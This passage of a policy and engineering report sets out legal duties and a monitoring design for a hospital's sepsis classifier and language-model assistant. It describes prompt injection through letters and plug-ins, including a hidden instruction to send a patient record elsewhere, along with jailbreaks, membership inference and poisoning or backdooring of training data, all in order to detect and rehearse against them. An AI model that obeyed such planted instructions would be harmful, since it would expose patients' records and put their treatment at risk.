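| Monitor after launch (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies since August 2, 2026, but has little practical effect yet |
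| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Same as Article 72 |
| Test, secure and report incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2, 2025 |

Articles 72 and 73 have little effect because the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed sections. The Act will also exempt systems launched before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A sepsis model that counts as a regulated medical device could launch in early 2028 and, if its design never changes significantly, never become subject to these duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

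The European Commission also has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires.

### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must carry out adversarial testing, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

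These duties fall on companies such as Anthropic and Google, not on a clinic that uses their models. The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems where one company built both the model and the product. The office can order such a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance, which could include logs the company would otherwise delete.

### When is a model anonymous?

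The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any system that processes personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. It does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer who can show that a trained model is anonymous avoids many of its duties.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even if the model contains no readable records. A model designed to provide data about the people whose data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

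For other models, the board set two conditions. Using any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, there must be only an insignificant likelihood of:

1. extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
2. obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. A filter on the outputs can help meet the second condition but not the first, because someone who has the model's files can run the model without the filter.

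Regulators must consider what other information an attacker might hold, how much time and money an attack would take, and who can access the model. They may therefore accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. The EDPB lists membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text among the attacks to test for. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that test covered.

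The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. Regulators should look for the threat model, measurements of re-identification risk, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. If they can't confirm that the protection worked, they may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. A clinic that wants to call its model anonymous therefore needs audit results like those from likelihood-ratio tests and canaries.

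### What has changed since the opinion

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, as IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* explains. The case concerned comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, Chiara (2025) calls the court's position a relative approach to data protection.

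Applied to AI, the ruling could mean that a model trained on Anna's letters is personal data for an insurer that already has one of those letters, but anonymous for a stranger who has none. This would not help the clinic much, because it still holds the original files and, if it opens the model to the public, can't know whether the insurer is among the users. The relative approach is more useful to a contractor that receives the model under strict controls and has no way to identify anyone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July as a draft for consultation, accept that data may be anonymous for one entity but not for another.

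Lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR. The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, but the member states want to keep the existing one, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not agreed its position by October 22, 2026, so negotiations on a final text could not begin. The AI Act amendments are separate and have already become law.

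### Is membership inference a data breach?

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay. The Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. For now, the existing deadline and threshold apply.

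The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The regulation does not mention membership inference, and Opinion 28/2024 deals with anonymity rather than breaches, so neither settles whether a successful membership inference attack counts as a personal data breach.

The main argument against calling membership inference a breach is that nobody needs to break in. The attacker may have a valid account and submit ordinary records, and the model answers as designed. The attacker also gets only a probability that a record was in the training data, not a copy of the record. On this view, the operator may have violated other parts of the GDPR by deploying a leaky model, but the 72-hour rule does not apply.

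The second point is weak. The EDPB accepts that information inferred from a model can be personal data even when it is inaccurate, and a 98% probability that Anna attended an addiction clinic could harm her as much as a copy of her file. The first point is stronger, but the GDPR requires operators to protect data against unauthorised disclosure. If an outsider deliberately gets past that protection, it is reasonable to call the result a breach of security, whatever interface they used.

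An operator should therefore treat a successful attack by an outsider as a breach. A bad result in an audit by the operator's own staff does not by itself start the 72-hour reporting period, because nobody unauthorised learns anything. The operator still has to fix the weakness, and the result undermines any claim that the model is anonymous.

### The United States

Every US state has a data breach law. These laws typically apply when someone acquires computerised data of listed kinds, such as a name with a social security number or, in many states, medical information. They are a poor fit for membership inference, because the attacker deduces whether a person's record was in the training data without acquiring the record.

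Federal health privacy rules under HIPAA fit it better. They cover any unpermitted disclosure of protected health information, which includes the fact that someone was a hospital's patient. The hospital must presume a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. It then has up to 60 days to tell patients.

A few states also require AI incident reports. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so a leak of patients' names from a hospital model would not normally be reportable under either.

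The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after launch, and listed data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage among the threats to consider. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but they would rarely have to report a privacy leak alone. NIST's guidance, including the monitoring report AI 800-4, is voluntary.

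### A hospital model reveals its patients

Suppose a hospital in the EU has trained a model only on its addiction patients, and partner clinics use it to predict relapse. At 9:00 on Monday, a monitor flags a clinic's account that has submitted the records of 400 people, none of whom had an appointment there. The model returned a confidence score for each.

This alarm shows suspicious use but does not yet show a leak. The investigators compare the 400 records with the training data and find that 60 of the people were in it. They then run a membership test on the logged scores. It flags 25 people, 24 of them correctly. By 15:00 on Tuesday, they also know that someone stole the account's password.

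Under the privacy board's guidelines on breach notices, an organisation counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. If the hospital reaches that point on Tuesday at 15:00, its deadline is Friday at 15:00. A regulator might argue that it should have been certain sooner, so the hospital should record when it learned each fact.

| Who must be told | Deadline | Evidence or condition |
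|---|---|---|
| The hospital, if an outside company runs the model for it | Without undue delay | The company has become aware of a breach |
| The privacy regulator | 72 hours after the hospital becomes aware | A risk to patients is not unlikely. The report gives the approximate number of people, the likely consequences and the response, and details can follow later |
| The patients | Without undue delay | A high risk is likely, as with an addiction diagnosis |
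| The national cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | The hospital falls under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, and the incident caused or could cause severe disruption or considerable harm |
| The authority that enforces the AI Act | 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | The incident led to a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty falls on the model's provider |

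The hospital should tell all 60 patients, not only the 24 its test identified, because the attacker may have used a better test. The person the test wrongly flagged was never a patient but could also suffer if the attacker makes the same mistake.

A US hospital in the same position would have up to 60 days to tell the 60 patients. Because the breach affected fewer than 500 people, the hospital could wait until after the end of the year to report it to the federal government.

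EU operators may eventually have less paperwork. Member states want each country to have a single entry point for incident reports, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In June, the board adopted a draft common template for breach notices, according to the security company Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

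### How much detection is enough?

None of these European and American laws sets a minimum detection rate. The AI Act requires measures "where appropriate" (Article 15) and monitoring in proportion to the risk (Article 72), and the GDPR requires appropriate security. Providers will have to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify a true positive rate, a false positive rate or a set of attacks to use.

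Technical standards could fill this gap, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated.

Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single required detection rate, since a provider required to catch 95% of attacks could test its detector on easy ones. But without a required rate, a hospital that has installed a poor detector can't easily tell whether it has met its duty, and neither can a regulator. A duty to publish the test conditions along with the results would be harder to evade, and the documentation that the EDPB wants regulators to look for comes close to this.

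The word "insignificant" in Opinion 28/2024 is just as hard to apply. Suppose a model is trained on data from 10,000 patients plus 500 planted canaries, and an audit identifies none of the canaries. At 95% confidence, the true identification rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If patients' records are as exposed as the canaries, up to 60 patients could be identified. The audit therefore can't show that the risk is insignificant for every patient, which the opinion requires.

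## What would a monitoring design that covers both risks look like?

Suppose a cancer hospital runs two AI systems. One is a classifier that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital trained it on its own patients' records, and ten partner clinics can also send it records to score. The other is an assistant based on a language model that the hospital rents from an outside provider. It reads patient records and incoming letters, drafts replies and can send messages. Outsiders could manipulate either system, and either could reveal who has had cancer.

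### Who could attack, and what would they gain?

A threat model lists possible attackers, the access they have and what they want. For this hospital it might look like this:

| Attacker | Access | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest insurer with a partner clinic's stolen password | Queries to the classifier | Finding out who has had cancer |
| Sender of a letter | Text that the assistant reads | Patient records, or a change in someone's treatment |
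| Curious or bribed employee | A valid hospital account | One patient's records |
| Employee who contributes training data or guidelines | The training set or document store | Hidden errors in later scores or advice |
| Criminal who has broken into a supplier | A model update, plug-in or search tool | Access to many hospitals at once |

The hospital's own tools can also carry an attack. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that planted instructions can arrive through compromised plug-ins or retrieval systems without the user noticing. The hospital should therefore label text from these tools as outside material, just like text from a letter.

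*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack trees to rank the threats to a medical assistant. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Some steps are alternatives, and others are all necessary. To poison a model, for example, an attacker needs access to the training data, an active retraining schedule and weak checks on new data. The hospital can block this path by removing any one of these conditions.

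The researchers score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20 (4 × 5), corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and mixing up two patients' information 9. They set these scores by judgement and still plan to have clinicians and security staff review them. They scored only attacks on treatment, so leaks of records have no score. The ranking is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show that a risk scored 20 is about twice as bad as one scored 9.

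An attack can also succeed without doing much harm. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases for prompt injection, measures clinical harm as well as whether the model followed the injected instruction. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) cites MPIB's results as evidence that these two measures can differ substantially. For example, an injected instruction that adds praise for a clinic to a patient's summary is a nuisance, but one that removes a penicillin allergy could kill the patient. The hospital should rank alarms by possible harm to patients as well as by the detector's score.

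### Five layers and six stages

Naveed and colleagues divide a live system into five layers. In this hospital they are:

| Layer | Sepsis classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Lab results and vital signs on their way to the model | Text extracted from letters, and the document index |
| Inference | The risk score | The model's reply |
| Agentic | None | Record lookups, searches and messages |
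| Serving infrastructure | The hospital's servers and stored model | The provider's servers and the connection to them |
| Application | The ward's alert screen and the clinics' access | The screen where staff read and send drafts |

None of the 94 sources in the review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. This is partly because an ordinary classifier has no agentic layer, but the review found no complete example for agents either. This hospital would have to combine several tools.

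The review also divides monitoring into six stages. The operator defines what to measure and what counts as normal, observes the system, detects deviations, notifies someone, analyses the cause and responds. Published methods cover detection much better than analysis or response. The review found only two main kinds of response: blocking or correcting outputs, and automated retraining, which would be a mistake after a poisoning attack.

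The most commonly reported challenge in the reviewed sources is finding where a problem began. Naveed and colleagues recommend an identifier that follows each request through every layer. If the hospital gives a letter an identifier on arrival and attaches that identifier to every lookup and message that follows, an investigator can trace a blocked message back to the letter with one search.

### What to watch

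| Risk | Signal | Where to read it | Baseline | Starting threshold | Cadence | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered data sent to the classifier | Record far from the training data, or readings that change impossibly fast | Preprocessing, inference | Each ward's last four weeks | Most unusual 0.1% of records | Every request | Data science team | Show the score with a warning and ask staff to recheck the readings |
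| Membership inference | Near-copies of one record, or patients with no link to the clinic | Inference, application | Each clinic's usual queries | 10 near-copies or 3 unlinked patients in an hour | Hourly | Security team | Slow the account down |
| Planted instructions | Hidden text, or an action the task does not need | Preprocessing, agentic | Permitted actions for each task | Any action not on the list | Every request | Security team | Hold the action and ask the user |
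| Jailbreak | Flag from the provider's classifier | Inference | Flags on normal hospital traffic | One severe flag, or three others in a day | Every request | Provider, then security team | Refuse the request and log it |
| Bulk theft of records | Number of patients in outgoing data | Agentic, application | Usual messages for each role | 20 patients to a new recipient | Every message | Security team | Block the message |
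| Patient data in the wrong reply | A patient the user may not see, or a canary | Application | Access rights | Any match | Every reply | Privacy officer | Withhold the reply |
| Poisoned data or backdoor | New errors in one patient group or from one source | Preprocessing, inference | Previous version and an older trusted one | 10 new errors in one group | Each update | Data science team and clinical safety lead | Hold the update |
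| Leak of training data | Planted canaries that the model treats differently from unplanted ones | Inference | Unplanted canaries and the previous audit | A clear rise, or any canary in full | Each update | Privacy officer | Hold the update |
| Tampered classifier | Hash of the model file | Serving infrastructure | Hash of the approved version | Any mismatch | Hourly and at every restart | IT department | Copy the file, then restore the approved version |

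The evidence for these signals varies. A changed hash reliably shows that the file has changed, and *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter from an online course, recommends this check along with a way to restore earlier versions. PrivMon's tests support looking for near-copies, but they covered only photographs, so the hospital would have to test the method on its own patient records. The list of permitted actions is based on sound reasoning about access, but its detection rate has not been measured.

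The thresholds in the table are judgements. So are the owners and most of the cadences, because Rao and colleagues list who should monitor and how often among the field's open questions. After a trial in shadow mode, the hospital should set thresholds that produce no more alerts than its staff can handle.

A small hospital can't appoint a separate person for each row. In the United States, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give these duties to existing committees, with a part-time coordinator.

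### Every request, every hour and every update

Checks on the classifier have to be fast, and they should never delay a score that ward staff are waiting for. The software can show the score immediately and add a warning a moment later if the record looks altered.

The assistant can afford more checks. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose this order:

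1. Verify the user's identity and limit how many requests they can send.
2. Screen the input for known attacks.
3. If the model wants to use a tool, check that it has permission.
4. Send high-impact actions, such as changing a record, to a clinician or administrator for approval.
5. Filter the reply before the user sees it.

The order is sensible because the checks that need the fewest resources come first and nothing irreversible happens before approval. But Goh and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say it still needs validation in real hospitals.

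If the assistant proposes 2,000 high-impact actions a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, staff will spend more than eight hours a day on approvals. They will probably start to approve actions without reading them. The hospital can avoid much of this by giving the assistant fewer powers. If it can only draft a message, the doctor who reads the draft before sending it has already checked it.

Every hour, the software compares each account's queries with its earlier ones and with the clinic's list of patients. It also adds up the flags on each account and looks for links between accounts. It should keep weekly totals for a year or more to catch slow campaigns. These totals reveal less about patients than stored queries do.

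An hourly check can come too late to prevent a privacy leak. If the classifier returns an exact score, one query per person may be enough for membership inference. A clinic limited to 60 queries an hour could therefore expose up to 60 people before the next check. The hospital could give partner clinics only "low", "medium" or "high", and reserve exact scores for its own wards. The clinics would lose some detail, and clinicians would need to judge whether that is acceptable.

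At each update, the hospital compares the old and new versions on the same cases, scans for backdoors if it has the model's files, repeats the canary audit and measures the detectors' false alarms again. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends testing with data that represents current patients and keeping a copy of the old system so staff can restore it. It also recommends that hospitals control changes to an assistant's standing instructions, because a new sentence there can change its behaviour as much as a new model can.

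### What the provider and the hospital can see

The hospital built the classifier, so it can inspect everything from the training data to the server logs. For the assistant, it shares the evidence with the provider:

| Evidence | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, activations and training data | Yes | No |
| The same attack on other customers | Yes | No |
| Prompts and replies | Yes, for as long as the contract allows | Yes, if it keeps them |
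| Who sent a letter, and whether the sender is new | Only if the hospital passes it on | Yes |
| Whether the user is treating the patient | No | Yes |
| What happened to the patient afterwards | No | Yes |

The provider is therefore better placed to recognise a jailbreak that has already appeared elsewhere, while the hospital is more likely to notice that a doctor's assistant is looking up a patient the doctor has never treated.

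Goh and colleagues make developers responsible for screening inputs and filtering outputs. They assign user accounts, rate limits and audit logs to the hospital's security team, and approval of important actions to clinicians. This division is clear, but it leaves too much of the screening to the developer, who can't tell whether an email address in a letter is new to the hospital. The developer and the hospital should both screen inputs, each using the evidence it has.

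Traditional ways of managing supplier risk struggle with AI products, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cyber Third Party Guide* (2026). For this design, the contract should settle at least these points:

- **Logs:** what the provider keeps, for how long, and whether it will preserve records when the hospital reports an incident.
- **Warnings:** how soon the provider must report a breach or a serious flag. Twenty-four hours would leave the hospital time to meet its own legal deadlines.
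- **Updates:** how much notice the hospital gets, what test results come with an update, and how long the old version stays available.
- **Suspension:** whom the provider must call before it cuts off the hospital, and whether it can suspend one user instead.
- **Tests:** permission to send planted attacks, which might otherwise get the hospital's account banned.
- **Components:** a list of the models, software and other companies that the product depends on.

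The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends the list of components and evidence of testing after updates. The 24-hour limit and the suspension rule are judgements.

### Responses and the harm of false alarms

The hospital can respond to an alarm in seven ways, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | When to use it | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The signal is weak | None to care, though the stored data adds a privacy risk |
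| Slow down | An account sends an unusual series of queries | A busy clinic waits longer for scores |
| Ask for confirmation | An action may come from planted text | A few seconds, or careless approvals if it happens often |
| Block | One action could do serious harm | An urgent referral arrives late |
| Suspend the account | Several independent signals point to the account | A clinic loses its sepsis scores, which may delay a diagnosis |
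| Roll back | The evidence points to an update or new data | The hospital loses recent improvements |
| Withdraw the model | No version is safe, or harm continues and the cause is unknown | Every ward loses its sepsis warnings |

A simple rule for choosing a response compares two harms. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, A the harm of the attack if nobody responds, and F the harm of responding to a false alarm. If the response stops the attack completely, it is worth making when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

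p > F / (F + A)

If the hospital judges that a leaked patient list would be 1,000 times as harmful as a delayed message, it should hold the message whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. If hiding a correct sepsis score would do as much harm as showing a manipulated one, the hospital should hide a score only when the probability is above 50%. Very few alarms will reach that probability, so the classifier's first response is a warning. The formula is exact, but the harm values are judgements that clinicians should help to set.

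Withdrawing the classifier can be more dangerous than the suspected attack. If the classifier leads to earlier diagnoses for two sepsis patients a day, withdrawing it for three days because of a false alarm would delay about six diagnoses. The hospital can often choose a narrower response. If it suspects membership inference through a partner clinic, it can cut off that clinic's access and keep providing scores to the wards. A clinician should phone the clinic to arrange another way of checking its patients.

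Stopping an assistant halfway through a task can also cause harm. If it has cancelled one drug order but not yet placed the replacement, the patient may miss a dose. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says hospitals must be able to interrupt an agent midway, hold its remaining actions for human review and test this at least once a year, without endangering patients. It also calls for manual procedures for staff to use when an AI system is unavailable.

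Naveed and colleagues suggest automating new responses gradually. At first the software only recommends a response, then it acts with a person's approval, and it acts alone only after the response has proved correct. In this hospital, software could eventually carry out the first four responses alone. For the other three, a security officer and a senior clinician should decide together, and both need to be on call at night.

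### Attack, drift or fault?

Suppose the classifier starts giving lower scores to patients on one ward. The patients may really be healthier, a machine may be sending wrong values, or someone may have tampered with the data or the model. Investigators can narrow this down step by step:

1. They check what changed just before the scores fell. A new blood analyser or software release suggests a fault.
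2. They run saved patient records through the classifier again. If the old records now get different scores, the model or its software has changed. If the scores are the same, the cause is probably in the new data or the patients.
3. They trace the affected records to their sources. Drift tends to appear across many devices and users, a fault often follows one device or program, and an attack may follow one account or contributor.
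4. They look for independent evidence. Paper charts can show whether the patients' readings were really lower, and login records can show whether someone used an account at an odd hour.

Leest and colleagues note that monitoring rules often exist only in chat messages or personal notes. The hospital should keep planned changes, seasonal patterns and normal ranges in one shared record, so that whoever is on call at night can finish the first step in minutes.

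No single clue is decisive. Suppose that one in 200 unexplained changes is an attack, and that finding all the affected records under one account is 50 times as likely in an attack as in drift or a fault. That finding would then raise the probability of an attack from 0.5% to about 20%, which would justify copying the evidence and restricting the account, but not withdrawing the classifier.

A drift alarm while accuracy looks normal doesn't necessarily mean there is an attack either. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a study in which COVID-19 caused the drift.

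The opposite mistake is to mistake an attack for ordinary bias. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which an employee adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. Because the errors resemble known inequalities in healthcare, nobody suspects an attack for years. A hospital can guard against this by checking the source of the training data whenever it finds a gap in accuracy between groups. It could also retrain a test copy without one contributor's images and see whether the gap disappears.

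### Preserving the evidence

Repairs can destroy the evidence of an attack. Restarting the assistant may erase its session memory, and restoring the classifier overwrites the altered file. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore tells hospitals to save the model's weights, settings and logs before they repair anything. If data is still leaving the hospital, staff should cut that connection first.

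Investigators should save the original letter, with any hidden formatting, as well as the text extracted from it. They also need copies of the document index and the assistant's memory, and should ask the provider to preserve its logs. They should record a hash of each copy, who made it and when, to help show that nobody has changed it. They should keep the copies in storage that the accounts under investigation can't access.

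The same records show which patients may need help. Suppose a false dosing guideline was in the document store from Monday to Thursday, and the log shows the assistant used it in 140 answers about 90 patients. Clinicians can then review those 90 patients instead of everyone treated that week. Before the system goes back into use, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the hospital to fix the root cause and test the model again, partly with data typical of the incident period.

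### Rehearsing with planted attacks

The hospital can test the whole design with invented patients and letters. One letter might contain a hidden instruction to send an invented patient's record to an address the hospital controls. A tester with a partner clinic's account could submit records of invented people who have no link to the clinic. The data science team can rehearse a poisoned update by planting a backdoor in a copy of the classifier that is never used on a ward.

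Rehearsals should include harmless causes too. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, including several at once, and checking whether the monitoring can trace each to its source. A team that faces a broken lab connection one month and a planted attack the next has to practise telling them apart. *MPIB* could supply cases for the assistant, since it includes harmless and borderline requests as well as attacks, both direct and through retrieved documents.

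For high-risk systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends attack tests before launch, after major updates and at least once a year. It also recommends discussion exercises with security staff, clinicians and suppliers. A useful exercise would start with a phone call at 2:00 a.m. and have participants work out who may suspend a clinic's account, how its patients would get their sepsis checks, and whether anyone at the provider can be reached at that hour.

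The team should record how long detection and containment took, whether it found the right cause, and whether any response would have delayed care. It also needs a private list of every invented patient so that staff can remove them all afterwards and nurses don't try to find them.
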